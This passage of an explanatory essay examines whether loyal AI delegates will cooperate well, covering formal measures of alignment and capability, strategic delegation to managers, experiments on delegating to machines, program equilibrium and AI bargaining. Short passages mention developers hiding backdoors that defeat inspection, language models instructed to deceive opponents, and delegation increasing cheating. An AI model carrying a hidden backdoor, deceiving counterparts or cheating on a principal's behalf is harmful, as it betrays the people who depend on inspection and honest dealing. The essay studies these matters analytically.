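The delegates are loyal, so these are the principals' payoffs too. Defecting gains a delegate 0.01 whether or not the other cooperates. Both therefore defect, and each principal gets 0 instead of the 1 each would have got if both had cooperated. Sourbut and colleagues measure this loss as a share of the range between the lowest and highest payoffs, which here is 1.01 − (−0.01) = 1.02. The loss is 1/1.02, or about 98%.

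If the gain from defecting is *e*, and the other payoffs change to match, the principals lose 1/(1 + 2*e*) of the payoff range. In the prisoner's dilemma over the printing press, *e* was 0.5, so they lost half the range. If *e* were 0.001, they would lose 99.8% of it. The less a delegate gains by defecting, the larger the share its principal loses.

Delegates may fail to cooperate even when they want almost the same thing. The paper proves this with the traveller's dilemma. An airline has lost two identical suitcases and asks each owner separately what one was worth. It pays both owners the lower claim, plus a small bonus for whoever claimed less and minus a small penalty for whoever claimed more. Each owner gains by claiming slightly less than the other, and this reasoning leads them both to the lowest claim allowed. As the range of claims grows and the bonus stays small, the owners' payoffs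 become nearly identical in every outcome, so their collective alignment approaches 1. But the lowest claim remains the only equilibrium, and the share they lose also approaches 1.

These results depend heavily on what counts as individual capability. IC measures whether a delegate responds well to the others in the game as it stands. A delegate that drafted an enforceable contract and offered it to the other side would be changing the game, which IC does not measure. Sourbut and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma is defect, and that delegates with better cooperative capabilities would not be facing one. Kosoy and Shulman could agree, since they expected capable systems to build the contract. Nobody in the 2021 thread was defending the idea that Lemma 2 refutes, which is that loyalty and good responses are enough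 by themselves.

### What each shortfall costs

According to Proposition 1, the four measures can vary independently. Whatever the values of any three, there is a game in which the fourth takes any given value between 0 and 1. So delegates can cooperate very well without being loyal, and even perfect loyalty doesn't ensure that they can cooperate.

Under Proposition 3, delegates with perfect individual and collective capability reach the highest total payoff available to themselves. If they are also perfectly aligned with their principals, the outcome is efficient for the principals, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. The outcome need not be fair or give the principals their highest total payoff.

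The reason is that perfect alignment fixes what a delegate prefers but not how heavily its preferences count against another delegate's. Suppose two delegates are choosing a delivery time for their principals. A morning delivery is worth 10 to the first principal and 2 to the second, and an afternoon delivery is worth 4 and 6. The morning has the higher total, 12 against 10. If the second delegate has exactly its principal's preferences but expresses them on a scale three times as large, as 6 and 18, the delegates' totals are 16 for the morning and 22 for the afternoon, so they choose the afternoon. Both times are efficient, and both delegates are loyal by the paper's measure, but the second principal's preferences have counted three times as much as the first's. Sourbut and colleagues call a match between the delegates' scales and their principals' scales *calibration*. When calibration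 is also perfect, the delegates reach the principals' highest total.

The model takes the scales as given. The paper says they could come from the principals' instructions or from exchange rates between goods, but adds that either might be unfair. In a real negotiation, the parties would be disputing the weights themselves. Two delegates with a CC of 1 have, by definition, already settled on one of the efficient outcomes, so the model assumes a solution to the bargaining problem without showing how to reach one.

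Theorem 1 puts the shortfalls together. In simplified notation, it says

L ≤ M + r × [E + (1 − CC) × G] + R,

where

- L is the principals' loss, meaning how far their average payoff falls short of the best average they could have had;
- M is the cost of misalignment, which is zero if every delegate's IA is 1 and weighs more heavily for principals with stronger preferences;
- E is the cost of individual mistakes, which is zero if every delegate's IC is 1;
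- G is the gap between the delegates' best average payoff and their worst equilibrium;
- r converts the delegates' payoffs to the principals' scale;
- R is a remainder for poor calibration, which disappears if the scales match or if all the delegates want the same thing.

Suppose the passengers had the same payoffs as their cars, and the cars made no mistakes. Then M, E and R would be zero, r would be 1, and G would be 4 − 3 = 1, so the formula reduces to L ≤ 1 − CC. The passengers lose 1 each on average with no cooperative capability and nothing with perfect cooperative capability.

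The theorem gives an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss may be far lower, since delegates can be lucky, or disloyal in ways that don't matter. But the individual mistakes in E can cause surprisingly large losses. For any rate of error, however small, the paper constructs a game in which perfect players would all get their best result and slightly imperfect ones could end up close to the worst.

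Collective alignment has its own formula because it limits what even perfect cooperation can achieve. If each car could somehow have the autobahn to itself, they would average 6. The best average they can actually achieve is 4, and no amount of skill can close this second gap of 2. The more similar the delegates' preferences are, the smaller this gap must be.

G may be the most useful part of the theorem for the wider dispute. Cooperative capability enters the formula only through (1 − CC) × G, so how well delegates cooperate hardly matters when selfish play already gives good results and G is small. If G is large, loyal delegates that can't cooperate get much worse results than those that can. How large G is in markets, lawsuits or arms races is an empirical question that no theorem about games in general can settle.

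The model also leaves out principals' ability to act after delegating, which the sufficiency claim relies on. Each principal delegates completely and then cannot recall its delegate, answer a question, give a new instruction or ask the delegates to sort out the problem. Sourbut and colleagues suggest that future work could extend the model to include principals who can act.

### Trying it on random games

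To check the formulas, they generated games with random payoffs and varied one measure at a time. In the main experiment, they set the other three to 0.9 and, at each step, drew 25 games, each with about ten possible outcomes. For each game, they found the outcomes that delegates with the given capabilities might reach and averaged the principals' welfare over them. Welfare rose with each of the four measures. It depended more on alignment than on capability, which they attribute to coordination being easy in such small games.

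They repeated this with games of roughly 10, 100 and 1,000 outcomes, and with the fixed measures set at values from 0 to 1. The overall pattern held, though the upper bound on losses became looser in larger games and at lower values. In another 100,000 simulated games, uneven scales could reduce the principals' welfare even when the delegates were fully loyal and had reached their own best total.

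In these experiments, the program chose outcomes to fit a given level of capability, and no machine learned or negotiated anything. The results therefore confirm the algebra and give some sense of how loose the bounds are, but they provide little evidence about how real delegates behave. In particular, they don't show that alignment matters more than cooperation in general, because payoffs drawn at random from a bell curve have no special tendency to resemble an arms race or a price war.

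Sourbut and colleagues also used 100 random games of various sizes to test how well an observer could estimate the four measures from a limited record of play. The alignment measures were much easier to estimate than the capabilities. To judge capability, the observer has to compare what the delegates achieved with what they could have achieved, and delegates with fixed abilities may never produce the better or worse outcomes needed for that comparison. The observer also has to see the delegates act both alone and together, because the observer can't infer performance in one setting from performance in the other. On this account, a developer who tests a negotiating system only by itself would learn nothing about its collective capability.

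### What "orthogonal" can mean

The orthogonality objection takes its name from the orthogonality thesis, which Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* made well known. The thesis says that a system could combine more or less any level of intelligence with more or less any final goal. It answered people who thought that a sufficiently clever machine was bound to be good. The objection answers people who think that a loyal machine is bound to be good at cooperating. But people can mean at least three different things by it:

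- *Possibility.* Any combination of loyalty and cooperative skill could exist.
- *Training.* Training a system to have one of them does not give it the other.
- *Lag.* The cooperative skill of real systems will in fact fall behind what their principals need.

Proposition 1 proves the possibility claim, but the proof depends partly on how the paper defines its terms. Sourbut and colleagues put independence first on the list of requirements they wrote before choosing their measures. They define alignment as a feature of the payoffs and capability as a feature of how the delegates play. To show that capability can vary while alignment stays the same, they keep the game fixed and let the delegates play it better or worse. They rejected a measure of alignment that would count only the outcomes self-interested players could end up with, because those outcomes depend on the players' capabilities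 and the two measures would no longer be separate.

Measuring loyalty and cooperative skill separately is useful for finding out which one has failed. But two things that can be measured separately may still be correlated in practice. One can imagine any combination of height and weight, yet taller people tend to be heavier. Loyalty and cooperative skill might be correlated in the same way if the methods that produce one also tend to produce the other.

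In February 2025, Rob Wiblin interviewed Allan Dafoe, a leading advocate of Cooperative AI and the first author of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Wiblin doubted that the subject needed special effort. He argued that an AI that can't cooperate with the others it meets is bad at its job, so developers already have a commercial reason to fix it. Dafoe agreed that almost any programme of AI development should produce some cooperative skill as a by-product, but argued that extra work now would make the skill arrive sooner relative to the systems' other abilities. He makes the same case for safety research, which the market would also pay for eventually.

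Wiblin also remarked that current AI models already seem very nice. Dafoe replied that a nice disposition is different from the ability to cooperate well. The models of early 2025 mostly talked to single users, and developers had rarely used them on cooperation problems, so their niceness was poor evidence of that ability. Dafoe also expected such systems to become less nice once people used them to negotiate, because people making a deal want a delegate who represents them faithfully.

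The sufficiency claim is about delegates that are both loyal and generally capable. To refute it, the objection has to establish the lag claim, that delegates that are very good at research, planning and prediction will still be too poor at bargaining, committing and trusting when it matters. An example of a loyal but clumsy negotiator, or a proof that one could exist, is not enough, because the negotiator might lack general capability. The training claim is not enough either, because a system might pick up cooperative skill from its general training rather than its alignment training.

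In the model, Proposition 1 separates individual from collective capability, so highly capable delegates could still be very bad at working together. But a delegate there has perfect individual capability if it responds perfectly to whatever the others do, which doesn't require it to invent a contract or check a rival's promises. General capability in real systems might well include those skills.

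### The super-cooperative AGI hypothesis

The opposite prediction, which Dafoe calls the *super-cooperative AGI hypothesis*, is that as AI systems approach and pass human-level generality, they will become so good at cooperating that they can solve the world's coordination problems among themselves. He did not endorse the hypothesis, but he thought it important to examine. If it is true, people can concentrate on making AI safe and aligned and leave coordination to the AI systems. This is the sufficiency claim, based on the idea that cooperative skill comes with general capability and is not capped at a low level.

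There are some good reasons to believe it. Wiblin pointed out that AI systems can exchange far more information than human negotiators would have patience for. A developer can also test a model in thousands of situations, show that it keeps a certain kind of bargain, and then send an exact copy to the negotiation, which nobody can do with a human diplomat. Dafoe suggested putting two delegates in a sealed box that releases only a proposed deal or a report that there is none. The buyer's assistant in the sale of the printing press could then reveal its limit of $100,000 without the seller hearing it. The seller's assistant would still hear it, though, so the box is less useful for settling the price than for keeping the limit secret from the seller.

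Dafoe then argued the other side. His weaker conclusion was that AI systems will be good at cooperating but not good enough to solve every global problem, and his stronger one was that they will be worse at it than people are. To support the stronger one, he pointed out that people are quite transparent to one another. They share a biology and much of a culture, they can read faces, and people in one democracy can read another's newspapers. AI systems could have much stranger goals. Few owners would stake a whole company on a coin toss that either doubles its value or destroys it, but a system that values each extra dollar as much as the last would be indifferent to the bet, and would take it at slightly better odds. Looking inside the other system might help, but a bargainer has little reason to let its opponent do that. A developer could also hide a *backdoor*, a secret trigger that makes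 a system behave very differently, which would make an inspector's findings about the system worthless.

The argument about strange goals bears less on the sufficiency claim than the one about backdoors, because it mostly concerns misaligned systems. A delegate that serves a cautious owner will be cautious with the company, so anyone who assumes alignment has already assumed away most of this problem. Backdoors are a concern even if both delegates are perfectly loyal. Each side still has to satisfy itself that the other's delegate will do what it promises, and that delegate may be loyal to a principal who intends to cheat. Alignment does not make a system easier for outsiders to trust, and might make it harder, since they know it serves someone else.

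Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) adds that, besides lacking cooperative capabilities, an intent-aligned system might misunderstand the particular preferences that matter for cooperation, a weakness that has little to do with strategy. A delegate could know its principal's everyday tastes and still misjudge how much she would give up to avoid a lawsuit, because she has never had to decide.

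Even if the hypothesis is true of the most advanced systems, it would not settle the lag claim. The Center on Long-Term Risk frames the problem as a comparison between two thresholds, since a system may become capable of a conflict its principal would rather avoid before it becomes capable of avoiding it. If skill at cooperating grows steadily with general ability but reaches the necessary level two years after the skill needed to start a trade war or a cyberwar, the optimists would be right about the long run, but the principals would still be in danger for those two years.

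How long such an interval would last depends on how quickly each ability improves and how much principals entrust to their delegates in the meantime. Dafoe wanted better measurements and proposed benchmarks on which developers would compete to build the most cooperatively skilled system. Experiments with groups of language models have since provided some evidence. A good benchmark would have to include partners that a system has not met before and whose principals have different goals, because a system that cooperates well with copies of itself may still fail to reach a deal with an unfamiliar one.

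## Companies that hire managers with different aims

The sufficiency claim assumes that every side's delegate is intent-aligned. People in the 2021 thread argued about whether competition would erode that loyalty. An older worry is that a principal may not want a loyal delegate, because a disloyal one can sometimes get the principal a better deal.

### An agent that cannot give way

In *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling explained how this could happen. A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer says he will pay no more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him, because the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. Buying the house for $18,000 would now cost him $23,000 in total,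 which is more than it is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and would rather take $16,000 than keep the house, the buyer gets the house for $16,000.

An agent can serve the same purpose as the bet. Schelling imagines a board that authorises its agent to pay at most $16,000 and then cannot meet again for several months. An agent may also have its own reasons to be stubborn. A driver who threatens to sue after a car accident might well back down, but an insurance company has a reputation to protect in later claims, so the other side takes its threat more seriously.

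In the sale of the printing press, the buyer's firm could send an assistant that the seller knows will never pay more than $65,000. The seller would accept anything above $60,000, so he agrees to $65,000, and the firm gets $35,000 of the $40,000 gain. A loyal assistant that opened with the same offer would probably do worse. The firm would rather pay $80,000 than go without the press, so the seller knows that an assistant that acted only in the firm's interest would raise its offer if he refused and waited.

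Greater skill may not help the loyal assistant. Schelling notes that a sophisticated negotiator can find it hard to seem as obstinate as someone who really is. But the tactic fails if both sides use it. If the seller has sent an assistant that will never accept less than $95,000, there is no sale and the two principals lose the whole $40,000. Schelling's example is a pair of bargainers who commit themselves by letter, each signing before the other's letter arrives.

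### Two firms and two managers

In the 1980s economists applied this idea to competition between firms. Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, studied owners who care only about profit and choose how to reward their managers. To illustrate their formulas, suppose two firms sell the same product, and the price minus the unit cost equals 12 minus the firms' total output. If both managers seek profit, each produces 4. The margin on each unit is 12 − 8 = 4, so each firm earns 4 × 4 = 16. Neither manager can earn more by changing output alone, since producing 3 or 5 against a rival's 4 would earn only 15.

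Now suppose that the first owner publicly promises his manager a bonus for every unit produced. In the scheme that John Vickers proposed in 1985, as *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) presents it, the manager maximises

profit + *a* × output,

where *a* is the bonus per unit. If *a* is 3, the manager behaves as though each unit cost 3 less to make. He produces 6, and the rival, facing a crowded market, cuts back to 3. The margin falls to 12 − 9 = 3, so the first firm earns 18 and the second earns 9. In Fershtman and Judd's model the bonus costs the owner nothing overall, because he can lower the manager's fixed salary to match.

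A profit-seeking manager could not get the owner this result by threatening to produce 6. If the rival cut back to 3, the manager would earn 20.25 by producing 4.5 but only 18 by producing 6. The rival would expect the manager to produce less than 6, so it would not cut back that far.

But the second owner can offer a bonus too. If each owner chooses the best bonus for himself given what the other has chosen, both settle on 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. If each owner has to choose between this bonus and none, their profits are:

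| | Second owner offers no bonus | Second owner offers bonus |
|---|---|---|
| **First owner offers no bonus** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **First owner offers bonus** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

The first owner earns more by offering the bonus, whatever the second owner does. The owners are in a prisoner's dilemma in which each one's move is to choose a delegate.

Suppose each owner first asks a faithful and highly capable AI adviser what kind of system should set the firm's output. Each adviser can do this arithmetic, so it might recommend a system that values output for its own sake. Both advisers would be serving their owners well, but each owner would be 4.48 worse off than if both had used profit-seeking systems. Sourbut and colleagues' model of delegation does not focus on how principals respond to one another's choice of delegates.

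A defender of the sufficiency claim could answer that good advisers would anticipate this and propose that both owners use profit-seeking systems. Each owner would then earn 16, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so the agreement would need the credible commitments of condition 4. The firms' customers would also have reason to object, because they benefit when the owners fail to cooperate and both offer bonuses, which lowers the margin from 4 to 2.4.

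The output-loving system is arguably loyal too, because it does exactly what its owner set it up to do. Christiano's definition allows this reading, since it is vague about what "what H wants" means. But the kind of system matters if the owners later want a truce. A system that shared their aims would help to arrange one, while a system that valued output would keep producing. The owners cannot solve this by keeping the power to overrule the system, because a rival who knew about that power would not have cut back in the first place. So if a delegate is useful as a commitment, its principal cannot simply ask it to cooperate later, which makes condition 6 harder to meet.

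### When a disloyal delegate pays

Fershtman and Judd's result depends on the strong assumptions that each manager knows the other's incentives and that owners rarely change the contracts. They are fairly realistic for executives whose contracts run for years, but less so for software, because an owner could announce a system that favors high output and quietly replace it overnight. A rival who suspects this has little reason to cut its own output.

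The owners must also need their managers' judgment. If they knew demand in advance, each could order his manager to produce exactly 4, and a manager under such orders would not react to the other firm's bonus. Fershtman and Judd think the owners would then probably settle on 4 each, because both would earn more. Bonuses make more sense when managers must respond to conditions the owners cannot see, which is a common reason for delegating. The incentive to distort managers' aims fades as the number of competing firms grows.

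If firms with somewhat different products compete by setting prices, the effect reverses. Each owner wants a manager who is reluctant to cut prices, because a firm that visibly keeps its price high encourages its rival to charge more. Suppose production costs nothing and each firm's sales equal 12 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. With profit-seeking managers, each firm charges 4 and earns 32. If the owners instead penalise their managers by about 0.55 for each unit sold, both prices rise to about 4.36 and each firm earns about 33.3. Both owners gain from having managers who do not share their aims, but customers pay more. Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, likewise found that delegation makes firms compete harder when they set quantities and behave more like colluders when they set prices.

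The outcome also depends on how owners and managers agree on contracts. In *The bargaining-sales-delegation game*, Fanti, Gori and Sodini let managers bargain over their incentives and found that the owners' dilemma can disappear, with both firms going back to maximising profit. So principals don't always hurt themselves by choosing delegates with different aims. Some AI researchers propose *surrogate goals*, which are deliberate changes to a delegate's aims that are meant to help both sides.

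### What people ask machines to do for them

The owners in these models calculate their best choice exactly. But in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, which used simulated self-driving cars, de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found that people who program a machine to act for them sometimes choose more cooperative behaviour than they would show themselves. In their first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, 96 Americans each played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with three other people. In each round, they chose between turning on the car's air conditioning, for their own comfort, and leaving it off, for the environment. Half decided on the spot and half programmed the car in advance. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off significantly more often. De Melo and colleagues argue that this is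 because programming makes the selfish short-term reward less noticeable.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) uses a game with a shared target. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. A player who contributes an equal share of 20 keeps 20 if the group succeeds, while a player who contributes nothing to a group that fails keeps 4 on average. Everyone therefore wants the group to succeed, but each player would prefer the others to contribute.

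Of 12 groups of people who played for themselves, 8 reached the target. When players instead chose one of five simple programs to play for them, 13 of 15 groups succeeded, and when they configured their own program, 7 of 8 did. With so few groups, chance could easily account for the difference. Groups of three people and three programs did about as well as people alone, with 11 successes in 16. Only about 8% of the configured programs never contributed. Most of the people who had delegated said they would rather play for themselves next time.

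Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that such programs work as commitment devices, because a player who has settled on a plan cannot abandon it out of temptation or fear that others will cheat. They also cite another experiment by de Melo in which people became fairer when they programmed a machine, and just as fair when they only stated beforehand what they would do in each situation. This suggests that deciding in advance makes people more cooperative, whether or not a machine carries out the plan. A delegate that keeps asking its principal for instructions might lose this benefit.

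A fixed plan can also be imprecise. *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 460 people in groups of four, a target of 80 and a 50% risk of loss. When players had three possible contributions per round, groups that delegated contributed more, averaging about 92 in the first game, but did not succeed more often. With five possible contributions, 91% of the groups that played for themselves succeeded, and the success rate was significantly lower among groups that delegated. The contributions of delegating groups varied more, so some groups overshot the target while others missed it. The programs could react to other players' contributions, but their owners could not correct them during a game.

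None of this tests Schelling's tactic directly, because a stubborn delegate is much less useful if the other side doesn't know it is stubborn. De Melo's drivers could not communicate in the first experiment, and the players in the 2022 study could not show one another which program they had chosen. Fernández Domingos and colleagues also cite three earlier studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed more selfish programs, closer to what game theory would recommend.

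More recent work gives further reason for caution. Terrucha and Nils Köbis are comparing several kinds of delegate, including language models that participants instruct in writing. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* (2026) reports that, in their first results, delegation made people more generous when they alone decided how much to give another person. But it reduced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a version of Chicken and the stag hunt, a game in which two players do best by cooperating but a player who cooperates alone does badly. People were more likely to delegate again if it had earned them more money. The full programme is due to include 3,200 participants, so the pattern may change.

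Principals can also get a machine to do things they would hesitate to ask for outright. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, gave people tasks on which they could earn more by cheating. People requested cheating more often when they could do so without telling the machine precisely what to do. A loyal delegate with vague instructions may therefore be less honest towards others than its principal would have been in person.

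Instructions vary in quality as well as in honesty. In *Agentic Interactions*, the economists Alex Imas, Kevin Lee and Sanjog Misra had people write instructions for AI buyers and sellers that then negotiated for them. The results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person, and depended heavily on who had written the instructions. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct a delegate to pursue one's actual objective "machine fluency". Principals who lack it may accidentally end up with a delegate whose aims differ from theirs. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) summarises a much larger contest, in which 286 people wrote prompts for language models that took part in 182,812 negotiations. The strategy in the prompt was again a central influence on the outcome.

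*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives the sufficiency claim more support. In the study, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, and each player privately valued the colours differently. Each person played three games with help from a language model. In one game it suggested offers, in another it commented on the player's own offers, and in another it could negotiate by itself. Only access to the model that negotiated by itself significantly increased the group's total gains. Players who were not using it also gained 21.6% more, because it proposed better trades for everyone. When the model only advised, people often changed or ignored its suggestions, and the trades became less valuable. Even so, 44% of people preferred the model that suggested offers, and only 19% preferred the one that negotiated for them.

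All the players had the same model and could choose whether to use it, but not what it should aim for. The experiment shows that capable delegates can find gains that people miss, but not whether people would have made those delegates tougher if they could have.

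## Programs that can read each other before they act

A publicly announced bonus is a weak commitment, because an owner can quietly change the manager's contract. Software allows a stronger one. In what game theorists call a *program game*, each principal submits a program that can read the other program's code before it acts, so neither side has to take a promise on trust. No setting is more favourable to the sufficiency claim, because delegates can make their agreements credible (condition 4) and cannot hide how they will behave.

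### Cooperation by matching text

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, started from a point that John von Neumann made in the 1940s: a computer program is a set of instructions, but it is also a file that other programs can read. His example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to open some disk space to public use. Instead of simply sharing or refusing, each submits this program:

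*If the other program's text is the same as mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If the buyer and seller both submit this program, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each side gets 1 under the payoffs from the sale of the printing press. If the buyer submits any other program, its text doesn't match the seller's, so the seller's program defects and the buyer gets at most 0. The same holds if the seller switches. Neither side can gain by being the only one to change programs, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs. Tennenholtz calls this a *program equilibrium*.

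The two sides play only once, no court enforces anything, and neither program gives any weight to the other side's payoff. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, a delegate can switch from cooperating to defecting without changing the other's move. Here the switch makes the other delegate defect too, so neither gains by switching. The idea is older than Tennenholtz's paper. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. It is also essentially the rewrite that Kosoy had in mind in the 2021 thread.

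Readable code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) note in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If the seller's program always defects, the buyer can do no better than to submit one that always defects too.

Exact matching is also fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, pointed out that two copies defect against each other if someone adds a comment to one of them, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, imagine two communities that each write their own version of the program. The versions follow the same rule and were written with equally good intentions, but they defect whenever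 they meet. Exact matching therefore suits parties that have already agreed on a text, and that agreement is a large part of cooperating.

### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program bases its choice on what the other program will do, regardless of how that program is written. Duclaux and colleagues describe one called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. A sound proof system proves only true statements, so DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

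Two copies of DupocBot cooperate with each other. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so the two searches seem to depend on each other without end. Both searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955. Suppose a proof system can show that *if* a certain statement has a proof, *then* the statement is true. Löb's theorem says that the system can then prove the statement itself.

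If the statement "both programs cooperate" had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, so both programs find it and cooperate. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of a proof, but real programs have to stop searching at some point. Critch's paper extended the theorem to programs with such limits, and two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is high enough.

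In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Bárász and colleagues (2014) built programs that search for proofs about how an opponent will act. These programs cooperate with one another even though their code differs, and no opponent can exploit them.

A program could also run the other program to see what it does. If both do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by adding some randomness. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations is about 20 levels deep on average before one cooperates outright. Every level above copies that move, so both programs always cooperate. Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program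 cooperates 5% of the time. With the payoffs used above, the defector averages 0.05 × 1.5 = 0.075, instead of the 1 it could have had by cooperating.

Simulation has limits in larger groups. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player game in which Oesterheld's program cannot sustain cooperation by all three. They also prove that, unless all the programs share a stream of random numbers, simulation cannot reach every outcome that text matching can.

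Language models can now read and write programs of this kind. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and replaced the class names with meaningless ones, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. The researchers also had models write programs to play against each other, and let each model read its rival's previous program before writing a new one. Models told to deceive their opponents did not score much better than those opponents. Both games, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a game about collecting coins, have one obvious cooperative outcome, so the experiment did not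 test bargaining.

### A hundred hours of computing time

Tennenholtz also proved a much more general and less comforting theorem. Each player has a floor, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the prisoner's dilemma, this floor is 0. Tennenholtz showed that any outcome the players can reach that gives each of them at least their floor is a program equilibrium of some set of programs.

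Many of these outcomes are lopsided. Suppose the buyer's delegate submits a program under which, if the two texts match, the buyer's side cooperates half the time and the seller's side always cooperates. The buyer then averages 1.25 and the seller 0.25. If the buyer insists on this text, the seller does best to submit it too, because any other text would yield 0. A mirror-image program favours the seller. If each delegate submits the version that favours its own principal, the texts differ, both programs defect and both principals get 0. Players who can commit therefore face a bargaining problem even in the prisoner's dilemma.

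In a simpler example, laboratories in Lyon and Turin share a supercomputer and have 100 spare hours to divide this month. Each sends a loyal delegate, which can demand either 60 hours or 40. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each laboratory gets what its delegate demanded. If they add up to more, all 100 hours go unused.

| | Turin demands 40 | Turin demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Lyon demands 40** | 40, 40 | 40, 60 |
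| **Lyon demands 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Demanding 40 always yields 40. If *p* is the probability that the other delegate demands 60, demanding 60 yields 60 × (1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 40 whenever *p* is below one third. Suppose each delegate puts the probability at 20%. Demanding 60 then yields 48 on average, while demanding 50 succeeds 80% of the time and yields 40 on average. Both delegates therefore demand 60, and neither laboratory gets any hours. Both are loyal and did the arithmetic correctly, but either would have demanded 40 if it had known that the other would demand 60.

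Readable programs don't always prevent this, even though each can see the other's demand. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting for their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, and the second slot reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

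Suppose each assistant is choosing between two programs. The stubborn program always names its own principal's favourite slot. The flexible program does the same unless it reads that the other program is stubborn, in which case it accepts the other's slot. The stubborn program gets 3 against a flexible one and 0 against another stubborn one. The flexible program gets 1 against a stubborn one and 0 against another flexible one, because each names its own principal's favourite. If each assistant thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that the other will submit the flexible program, both submit the stubborn one, and the meeting never happens.

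Each program can read the other perfectly and respond to it, but only after the assistants have chosen which programs to submit. Readable code therefore doesn't help an assistant predict which opponent its program will face.

### Three ways to avoid a clash

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, has since given a broader account of such bargaining in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026). In his model, two AI systems first prepare and then bargain. While preparing, each can commit to some or all of its bargaining procedure, seek or avoid information about the other's commitments, or spend time thinking and building new abilities. Bargaining begins once each knows exactly which program the other has committed to. DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that there is no private information. He expects neither assumption to hold in real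 bargains, but makes them to see what problems remain even then.

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), he asks why two such systems would not always make compatible demands, and considers three ways they might try to.

One option is for Turin's delegate to wait until Lyon's delegate has registered its program on a server that both trust, read it, and then choose its own program. This would avoid a clash, but Lyon's program can contain a clause that demands more if Turin's delegate looked first, since a delegate that looks probably plans to accommodate whatever it finds. If the clause demands 90 hours, a loyal delegate that has looked will take the remaining 10, because otherwise it gets nothing. Turin's delegate would expect to do better by committing to 60 hours without looking if it thinks the chance of a clash is below five sixths. Even if Lyon's delegate can't write such a clause, it can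 watch the server and lock in a high demand as soon as Turin's delegate has looked.

Turin's delegate could also commit without looking, but to a program that backs down when necessary. The program would start with a demand of 60, check whether this clashes with Lyon's, and drop to 40 if it does. The same difficulty returns, because Lyon's delegate has a reason to demand more from any program that backs down. A delegate that expects this may prefer a program that doesn't, and accept the risk. (Safe Pareto improvements, a proposal for limiting the damage when demands clash, are meant to avoid this weakness.)

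The third possibility requires no communication. If the two delegates reason in similar enough ways, each may conclude that the other will make the same decision it does. Demanding 60 would then guarantee a clash, so both would make compatible demands. DiGiovanni does not think we can rely on this. Two systems might accept the same theory of rational choice and still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts when they calculate. In an earlier post, *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), he also argues that competition need not make their methods more alike. How well a bargaining method works depends on the other party, so systems with different histories may learn different lessons.

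This third route looks more promising if both laboratories use copies of the same commercial model, because the copies would share far more than a theory. But they would have different instructions, different principals, and perhaps different information about each other, so they still could not be sure of reaching the same decision.

### Would rational delegates reach an equilibrium?

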